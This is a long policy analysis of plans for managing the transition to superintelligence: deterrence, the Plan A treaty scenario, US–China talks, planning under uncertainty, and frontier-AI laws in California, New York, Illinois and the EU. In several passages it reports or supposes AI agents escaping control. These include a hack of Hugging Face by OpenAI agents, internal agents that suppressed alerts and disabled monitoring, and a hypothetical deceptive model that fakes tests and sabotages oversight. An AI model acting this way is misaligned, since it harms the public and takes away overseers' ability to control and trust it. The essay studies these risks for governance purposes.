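Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think countries can restrain each other without inspections. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains, their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone. The threatened power would therefore attack the rival's data centres with cyberweapons, or even bomb them and their power supplies. If every country expected this, none would race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

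MAIM has an advantage over Plan A because countries could rely on it without first negotiating a treaty. But they would have to judge each other's progress mainly through spying, whereas Plan A would put inspectors inside the declared data centres. With less information, a government is more likely both to miss a dangerous project and to attack a harmless one.

Both proposals lack a clear warning sign. The critic of Plan A notes that radar can detect nuclear missiles after launch, and that each side knows the other can see them. Nothing comparable would show that an AI project had become dangerous. Experts would have to interpret the evidence, and they often disagree.

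Even fairly good monitoring could mislead a government. Suppose the other country has a 5% chance of cheating in any given year, and that monitoring raises an alarm 90% of the time if it is cheating and 10% of the time if it isn't. Only about a third of alarms would be genuine, because honest years are much more common. A government that destroyed data centres after every alarm would usually be attacking a country that had complied with the agreement.

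Better instruments would reduce false alarms, but someone would still have to decide whether missing chips meant a hidden project or an accounting error. Some critics consider this judgement the weakest part of Plan A. The plan's appendix on possible failures lists regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to go ahead. Incentives against cheating don't help much if officials persuade themselves that the evidence is harmless.

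An agreement therefore needs steps between an alarm and an attack, such as a surprise inspection, a deadline for an explanation, and limited penalties. Plan A has few such rules. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can learn on the job. American regulators think the technique is too dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it.

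The critic doubts that either government would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. A country that depended less on AI chips might also start the mutual destruction to gain an economic advantage. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. This reply is a fair defence of the plan as a general direction, but negotiators would need the missing rules before anyone could sign.

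### Would both governments agree?

The argument that China would agree rests mainly on the idea that it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. China also has safety reasons to agree, since rapid progress could disrupt its society too. But the critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China is ahead in industrial robots, batteries, electricity and many other industries. China's leaders may not believe they are losing, or may not think an eight-month lead would be decisive.

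Plan A answers that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but it also means that the country in the lead will usually be reluctant to make one. The best time to negotiate may be when neither country is confident of winning, or when both fear losing control of their own AI systems more than they fear each other.

The accidents of 2026 have not persuaded Washington that it can't control AI while the race continues, though Astral Codex Ten imagines that repeated shocks eventually will. AI agents breached Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, yet in November Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he also called the technology "almost completely good" but accepted that it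 needed careful oversight.

Chip policy has meanwhile become more adversarial. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes an American rule, announced on 16 November, that requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing has threatened countermeasures. The rule could make chips easier to track, which would help a future agreement, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to see tracking as a way to hold China back.

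Other countries would have their own demands. Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. Canada and Mongolia would have to accept data centres that other countries had deliberately left open to attack. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined US–China coalition could bring in other potential developers or suppress their projects. The two powers could apply a lot of pressure, but countries pressured into joining would have a reason to cheat.

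### The dialogue of 2026

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a far more modest step, starting an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" that would, in particular, keep powerful models away from groups outside government control.

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. China calls it an AI Dialogue and places the next exchange "in November", while the United States says "by November". The quoted commitments cover talks and communication about incidents, but not limits on training or inspections of data centres.

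The incident channel still needed practical rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and both would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

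In November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but without a text it is unclear what counts as a major military action.

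Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of that meeting. It is unclear whether the planned November round took place. Military contacts have continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes November meetings on crisis communication and on unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces. An agreement on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

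Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations currently allow. An incident channel can't verify compliance, because each country decides what to report and wouldn't report a secret project. The exchange of testing methods could be more useful for a future agreement. If American and Chinese evaluators learned to measure a model's hacking ability in the same way, their governments would have a common measure for setting a limit.

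## How plans deal with uncertainty

Anyone who writes a transition plan has to guess when dangerous models will arrive, how suddenly AI will improve, how hard alignment will be, what rivals will do, and whether superintelligence is coming at all. Even if American and Chinese evaluators agreed on how to measure a dangerous model, they could still disagree about when one will arrive.

### What the plans assume

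Plan A depends heavily on timing. In its scenario, the deal starts in 2029, and without a deal AI would fully automate AI research in 2030. Hamamoto says that when work on the plan began, Larsen saw about an even chance of progress at least that fast. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, and around the time of his Senate testimony in September 2026 he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. If he is right, a deal signed in 2029 has about an even chance of coming too late to prevent full automation.

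The group is less open about its political assumptions than about this disagreement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the scenario only works if politicians come to see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, and that most of them treat AI and China as separate issues. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that political views are shifting too fast for today's to be much help in predicting next year's.

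The table lists the main assumptions of five plans. The last column is a judgement about what must be true for each plan to work but has little support in the plan itself.

| Plan | Stated openly | Mostly unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's technical approach | Powerful AI is plausible by 2030, and general capability rises smoothly with inputs | Competition will leave time to use the safeguards |
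| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | Rivals may not stop, and AI may match top research teams from early 2027 | Dangerous changes will be slow enough to notice between reports |
| OpenAI's 2026 proposals | Nobody can predict which abilities will appear next | Early failures will be visible and small enough to survive |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence is close, China will cheat if it can, and American leaders choose wisely | Politicians will link AI to the race with China |
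| Barnett and Scher's halt | Alignment may take decades | Somebody will be able to tell when it is safe to resume |

Anthropic's policy is least affected by a wrong forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because the company's duties depend on what its models can do rather than on a date. A treaty is harder to time because governments need years to negotiate and prepare one, so they have to start before they know whether they need it.

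### Chains and parallel routes

One critic of Google DeepMind's approach lists eight conditions that must hold for it to succeed, and thinks there are many more. If the conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Every step looks safe, yet the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed. A plan like this is conjunctive, meaning that it needs every condition to hold.

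The calculation can mislead, because almost anything looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps. If the critic split one of the 90% conditions in two and gave each half 90%, the chance that both held would be 81%, although the plan hadn't changed. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. A company that has aligned one generation of AI probably has capable staff and sound methods, which improve its chances with the next. Depending on how the eight conditions are related, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever failed together, to 90%, if they always held or failed together.

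A plan can also still succeed after a condition fails. If people notice and repair half of all failures in time, the chance that any one condition makes the plan fail drops from 10% to 5%, and the chance of getting through all eight rises from 43% to 66%.

Google DeepMind's approach already has some protection of this kind, since its control measures are there in case alignment training fails. The critic gives it credit for that and wants more plans to be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

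1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875

or 87.5%. Three mediocre routes therefore do much better than a chain of eight very reliable steps.

That figure is too optimistic if a single problem could defeat all three routes. Let *c* be the chance of such a problem, *p* the chance that each route works when the problem doesn't occur, and *n* the number of routes. The chance of success is then

(1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

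With a 30% chance of a shared problem, the chance that at least one route works is 0.7 × 0.875, or about 61%. Adding routes could not raise it above 70%. A fourth route would raise it to about 66%, while cutting the chance of the shared problem to 10% instead would raise it to about 79%.

In AI safety, a single problem is likely to affect several routes at once because they depend on the same time, models and political support. If a rival's progress forces a company to hurry, the company has less time for alignment training, control measures and safety research. A deceptive model could also defeat all three by faking test results, failing to report problems when used as a monitor, and sabotaging research.

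Government plans have a similar weakness. A voluntary pause, a national law and a treaty may all fail for the same reason if political and business leaders think the danger is exaggerated. Measures that rely on different people and technologies give better protection. For example, an inspector can count chips without trusting any AI, and engineers can repair a hospital's software even if the United States and China never sign an agreement.

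### One detailed scenario

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a single story partly to find mistakes in the plan. Its members argue that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes how they repeatedly wrote up ideas that seemed good on their own, then found that the ideas conflicted with another part of the plan.

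This helps decision-makers find contradictions and missing steps. For example, Plan A's lack of rules for settling disputes is easy to spot because the 2031 chapter has to show two presidents bargaining over a new training technique. The gap could be harder to notice in a shorter policy paper that mentioned "a dispute mechanism" without describing it.

But each added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely to happen exactly as written. Krier, who worked for the UK government in 2018, objects that readers of a scenario have to argue within its assumptions, and that the detail makes it seem more coherent than it is. He also dislikes the idea of drawing up one big plan in advance. Governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, and he thinks societies should mostly proceed by trial and error, with precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons.

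The AI Futures Project answers with Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. The Allied invasion of Normandy quickly diverged from its plan, but nobody could have coordinated it without one. The group adds that Plan A allows ten more years of trial and error than a race would. The argument about trial and error is good for AI research but weaker for the deal itself, because once governments had moved most of the world's AI chips into jointly inspected data centres, they would find it hard to undo the move.

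Even people who like Plan A disagree about how much of it could go wrong and still leave it useful. Mowshowitz quotes Greenblatt, one of its authors, as saying that it is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves. Marius Hobbhahn initially felt that too many unlikely things had to go right for the plan to work, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans".

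*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group's list of open questions, helps to identify which parts of the plan can be delayed. In the scenario, governments become confident by January 2030 that they can manage the risk of someone stealing a model's weights. This could happen later, since governments could keep training paused for longer. But they eventually need to agree on whether they can prevent such thefts, or research could not safely resume.

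The estimate of how much a slowdown would achieve is less certain. The group's best guess is that giving researchers a tenth of the computing power would make runaway AI progress six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. A process that would have taken one year might therefore take between 3.5 and 8 years. If it took only 3.5, a government that had planned for six would need another way to slow it down.

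### Aims and predictions in the same story

In his critique *Selective Optimism*, Ngo calls Plan A an optimistic forecast, which mixes what its authors want with what they think could realistically happen. As a result, readers can't tell whether an unpleasant or surprising part of the story is a goal, a concession to political reality or a guess about what would happen.

Ngo's main example is the handover to AI in 2040. It could be the best outcome the group can imagine, the best it considers achievable, or a date that it hopes will persuade people. A politician who supports a slowdown but opposes the handover needs to know which, because opposing it means rejecting part of the plan if the handover is a goal, but may not if it is only a prediction. Ngo worries that people who hear only the title will think safety advocates want to give AI control of the world by 2040.

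He advised the group to remove every date after the start of the deal, since the pace after that would depend on safety research and on what voters wanted. Mowshowitz disagrees because critics would then complain that the plan had no dates. The group kept them. Astral Codex Ten explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", so at least that date is neither an aim nor a forecast.

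Krier made a similar complaint, and the AI Futures Project replied that it wishes it "could have done better here". It had written a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions", partly to make the distinction clear, and Larsen pointed Ngo's readers to it. The group still defends the format, arguing that most AI policy papers avoid making any real claims about the future. It is right that a vague paper is harder to prove wrong. But few people will look up a supplement while reading a story, and the group could have labelled each major event in the text as a recommendation, a prediction or a storytelling choice.

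### Several scenarios

Planners can also write several scenarios without recommending any of them. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describe five possible futures. These differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control its development.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI. It reduced them to nine that were as independent as possible, including whether AI automates AI research, whether alignment methods work on superhuman systems, and whether there is an international safety agreement. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those that were implausible, unhelpful or inconsistent, such as an American developer being a year ahead of everyone else while its best Chinese rival is less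 than a year behind. They sorted the rest into groups and developed the most useful ones into stories.

One of these, "The Plateau", shows how the outcome of a single event can change what a government needs. AI companies run out of good training data, and the leading developer bets on one last training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors lose interest and society has time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds and another company soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Within months, hackers remove its safeguards and use it to overwhelm small businesses and local governments. Officials who relaxed because progress seemed to be slowing would be unprepared for the second ending.

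Planning with several scenarios lets a decision-maker check whether a policy still works when its assumptions fail, but the scenarios also bring in assumptions of their own. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. It also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. The number of scenarios that include misuse is therefore not a guide to how likely misuse is.

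The five scenarios are not forecasts, and Anthropic likewise attaches no probabilities to its economic scenarios for 2030. Leaving out probabilities is honest, but it limits how much the scenarios can help a minister, who may learn that a policy fails in one of the five without knowing whether that scenario has a 1% or a 50% chance of happening.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are. One of their remedies is to look for choices that do reasonably well across many futures, even if they aren't the best in any. The invented costs below show how this works. A choice's "regret" in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best choice for that future.

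| Choice | Cost if superintelligence is near | Cost if it is decades away | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Build inspection capacity and wait | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Slow all development now | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Building capacity never produces the smallest loss, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. It also has the lowest average loss if the chance that superintelligence is near is between about 8% and 69%. Two people who put that chance at 10% and 60% could therefore support the same policy even though they disagree about the chance. Different assumed losses would give a different answer, and people who fear extinction would assign a far higher loss to doing nothing.

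Waiting makes sense only if officials know what they are waiting for. A branching strategy prepares a response to each of several possible events. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, recommends detailed plans for the theft of model weights, a threat of military action, a rival's AGI programme, an attempt to seize power from within, and the discovery that the risks are unacceptable. It also recommends that a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that managers don't assess their own project.

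The AI Futures Project's "Domestic-first Plan A" has a simpler branch. The United States would start by regulating American companies. If other countries regulated their own companies as strictly, it might not need a treaty, and if they didn't, it could then negotiate one. This is easier to begin than the original plan because the first step doesn't require China's consent.

Plans with many branches soon become unmanageable, since even five yes-or-no questions produce 32 combinations. Adaptive planning avoids the need for a separate plan for each combination. Planners choose an initial policy, list the assumptions it depends on, and pick "signposts", meaning observations that would show an assumption was failing. London's long-term flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works this way. Officials monitor sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone improvements to the city's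 defences.

An adaptive plan for AI might use signposts like these:

| Assumption | Signpost | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is many years away | AI makes AI research as a whole three times faster | Bring forward inspections and emergency powers |
| Capability rises smoothly | Large training runs produce dangerous abilities that smaller ones did not reveal | Take smaller steps and test more at each one |
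| Present alignment methods will work | The same fault keeps returning after retraining | Stop at a level that people can contain |
| Rivals are keeping an agreement | Inspectors find more missing chips than accounting errors explain | Hold surprise inspections, then apply penalties |
| Superintelligence is coming | Several much larger training runs bring little improvement | Relax the costliest limits and keep the defences |

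The Centre for Future Generations uses the threefold speed-up to define automated AI research. Planners would use these signposts to recognise when the plan itself needs to change, sometimes by becoming less strict, whereas a trigger for pausing, such as Anthropic's, is meant for a danger in a particular model.

The comparison with floods has limits because sea level rises over decades, which usually gives engineers time to act on a warning. AI may leave less time. If the monitoring equipment for a US–China deal takes two years to prepare and the first clear sign of runaway progress comes six months before the equipment is needed, governments have to start preparing it 18 months before they see that sign. A covert project or a misaligned AI might also hide the signs governments are watching for. Adaptive planning is therefore weakest when progress is sudden or AI is deceptive, the two cases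 that worry the AI Futures Project most.

### If superintelligence isn't coming

The technology journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts the premise of these plans and finds Plan A so implausible that he isn't sure where to begin. He describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. He thinks a system could be more intelligent than any human expert and still need experiments, factories and people's cooperation to get much done.

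Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a fuller version of this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades, because businesses and governments had to reorganise to use them. They expect people to remain in control of AI and to keep improving their methods of control. Since they consider forecasts of AI's dangers very uncertain, they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if those organisations fail.

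Krier accepts that AI may become superintelligent but doubts that such a system must be a single entity with drives of its own. He also thinks Plan A moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of a working business. The AI Futures Project replies that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals, and that developers talk about AI motivations because it helps them predict how AI will behave.

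Recent evidence partly supports both sides. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against assuming that companies will keep control easily, since it happened at one of the best-resourced developers. But Ngo points out that AI has so far had much less effect on the world than someone ten years ago would have expected from its test scores. Kokotajlo answers that using AI to speed up AI research is a real-world effect, probably the most important one. His reply matters only if faster research soon produces systems that change much else, which the two sides still dispute.

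Astral Codex Ten admits that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". This is too relaxed, because a government that had already adopted Plan A would have burdened business and restricted liberty to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Mowshowitz is more consistent, since he thinks anyone who rejects the plan's premise should oppose it and say so.

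Not every measure depends on the premise to the same degree, however.

| Measure | Value if Narayanan and Kapoor are right |
|---|---|
| Software repairs, biological defences and incident reports | High, because criminals and accidents remain |
| Company rules that require a pause at a dangerous threshold | Some, at little cost, because companies would seldom reach the threshold |
| Publishing training methods | Mixed, because small firms and researchers gain but developers lose trade secrets |
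| A register of large chip purchases | Modest, mainly for enforcing export controls |
| An international ceiling on capabilities | Negative, because it delays useful products and gives governments more power |
| Giving AIs the power to overrule leaders | None, because such systems would not be wise or trustworthy enough |

Measures that take effect only when a danger appears do well on this test. A treaty that limits everyone from the start does worse, because its limits are a heavy burden whether or not superintelligence is possible.

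Resilience also takes time to build. A local government like those in "The Plateau" can't replace its old software in the middle of an attack, so it has to start before the debate about superintelligence is settled.

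## What the law requires now and how it is enforced

Most plans for the transition to superintelligence are not legally binding, but the largest AI developers have some legal duties. California and the European Union already have rules for companies that train the most powerful models. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, as do some of Illinois's. All four sets of rules require companies to explain how they manage the risks of their models, but none requires them to explain their plans for the transition to superintelligence.

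### The four sets of rules

The first of the American laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is a hundred times the limit above which the MIRI draft agreement would ban training.

The law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

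New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of this, including the thresholds and the ten subjects. New York's original version was tougher, but an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so duties of this kind can win support from both parties.

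The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to a post on the AI Futures blog, which is written by the group behind Plan A. A company may try to show that it meets the Act in some other way, but it should expect close scrutiny. When the post appeared, before enforcement began, every leading American developer except Meta had said it intended to follow the Code.

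| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 calculations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, unless the company shows it is behind the frontier |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
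| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Days, depending on the incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Enforcing body | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator | State attorney general, with the emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |

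All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A company that committed many violations could owe California more, but a fine alone is unlikely to deter a developer that expects to earn billions from an early release.

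The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence but sells nothing is not a large frontier developer. It must still report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework, and all three states reserve these civil penalties for large developers. California could close the gap by updating its definitions, and its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to do so.

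### Publishing a plan, following it and having an adequate one

Suppose a company's framework promises to test each model once, just before release, to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Posting that promise online satisfies a duty to publish a plan. Releasing a model without the test breaches a duty to follow the plan. The company's staff may already have used the model for months before the test, but a regulator could object that a single test comes too late only if the company had a duty to have an adequate plan.

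California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with," and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. New York and Illinois use the same words. Companies used to adopt frameworks voluntarily, but the duty to comply makes the promises in them legal obligations.

None of the three states sets a standard for how good the framework must be. California and Illinois require it to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A framework that left out the protection of model weights would break these laws, but one that described weak protection probably wouldn't. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but it did not require due care.

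This arrangement penalises companies for being precise, because a company can clearly break a promise to stop training when a named test gives a certain result, but can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures".

The EU comes closest to requiring an adequate plan. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, and the Code requires their frameworks and tests to be "at least state-of-the-art". The AI Futures blog interprets this to mean that each company must be roughly as careful as its peers. If one developer improves its tests, the AI Office can ask the others to catch up. But if all the leading developers relaxed their safeguards together, they could become much less careful and still meet this standard.

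| Law | Duty to publish | Duty to follow | Duty to be adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act | Yes, in detail | Yes | No |
| SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | No, though an auditor assesses internal controls |
| EU AI Act and Code | Only where publication helps to assess or reduce risk | Yes | Yes, by comparison with the state of the art |

### When a company rewrites its framework

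The duty to follow a framework is weak if the company can easily change it. In all three states, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and it may make the framework weaker. If a test result meant that the framework required a pause, the company could remove that rule, carry on, and explain why almost a month later.

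SB 53 was already in effect when Anthropic revised its pause commitment in February 2026. The law allowed such a change as long as the company published and justified it. That requirement still has some value because it gives journalists, customers and employees a dated explanation to examine. A company that gave a false reason could also break the separate ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, and it remains liable for anything it did while the old version was in force.

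New York has a little more room to tighten its rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make regulations. The Act lets the office consider extra reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks directly. Requiring companies to give early notice of changes to their frameworks would fit within that power, but a veto over those changes would be much harder to justify.

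In the EU, a rewritten framework must still meet the state-of-the-art standard, so a company that weakened its rules while others kept theirs could be in breach even if it explained the change honestly.

### What the laws leave out

A company can comply with every American provision without deciding how far to develop AI. It does not have to name a level of capability at which it would stop, explain how it would use a lead over its rivals, or say what evidence it would want before letting AI manage AI research. The subjects it must cover include models that evade oversight during internal use, which is part of the danger of letting AI manage that research, but they do not include the decision to do so.

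The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the laws further. All three states define it as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A gradual transfer of authority to AI might never produce such an incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a framework can omit the risk that officials will use AI legally to entrench their own power.

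Under the EU Code, companies must forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk in their frameworks, and give the AI Office their reasons. Such a forecast belongs in a transition plan and helps officials prepare, but companies need not say what they would do if a model reached that level before its safeguards were ready. Companies must also model four kinds of danger in detail: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

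The AI Futures blog expects the Code to become much weaker when superintelligence is near, because developers may then gain more from using their best models to speed up research than from selling access to them. A company that no longer released its best models in Europe would stop sending reports on them, and a fine based on revenue would matter less to a company that no longer sought revenue. The blog hopes that the safety teams and habits built under the Code would survive. They may survive in companies that value them, which are also the companies that least needed the law.

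### Who would notice a breach

California depends mostly on what companies and their staff disclose. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any different schedule.

Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which generally must involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale in the definition. An incident without such harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. Lawyers could argue about each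 of those conditions. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summary of incidents is due in 2027.

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly, and share disclosures with directors quarterly, except any the employee has accused.

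But the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices that the company has skipped a promised test may not be covered, although broader whistleblower laws may help. Employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. New York's final law has neither whistleblower protections nor outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

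Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

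Such an audit would probably catch the company that skipped its biological weapons test. It would be less useful against a company that had promised too little, because the auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and it may forbid the auditor to copy documents or require the auditor to read them on its premises. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report. These limits protect trade secrets, but nobody in government is guaranteed to see all the evidence.

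In the EU, the Commission can request documents and evaluate models itself, and the Code requires independent evaluators to examine a model before release. An EU official who suspected a breach would therefore have more ways to investigate than an American one, as long as the model was on the European market.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far relies on older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, and his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without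 adequate safeguards and monitoring.

California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Press accounts do not mention a claim under SB 53. The older laws probably appealed to the state partly because they offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for penalties but does not authorise orders requiring a developer to change its practices. Bonta wants a judge to order such changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

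He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalties for 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, though a court might find many more than 400. An order to build secure testing environments would improve safety far more than either penalty.

The claims remain allegations. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances were deceptive and that the company missed signs of earlier escapes. He notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Similar problems at other companies are relevant to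 whether the attack was foreseeable, but they aren't much of a defence if OpenAI's precautions were poor.

The suit shows that a state may act against a company it depends on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta sued about four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, which is too slow to stop a dangerous training run.

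### Duties on governments to plan

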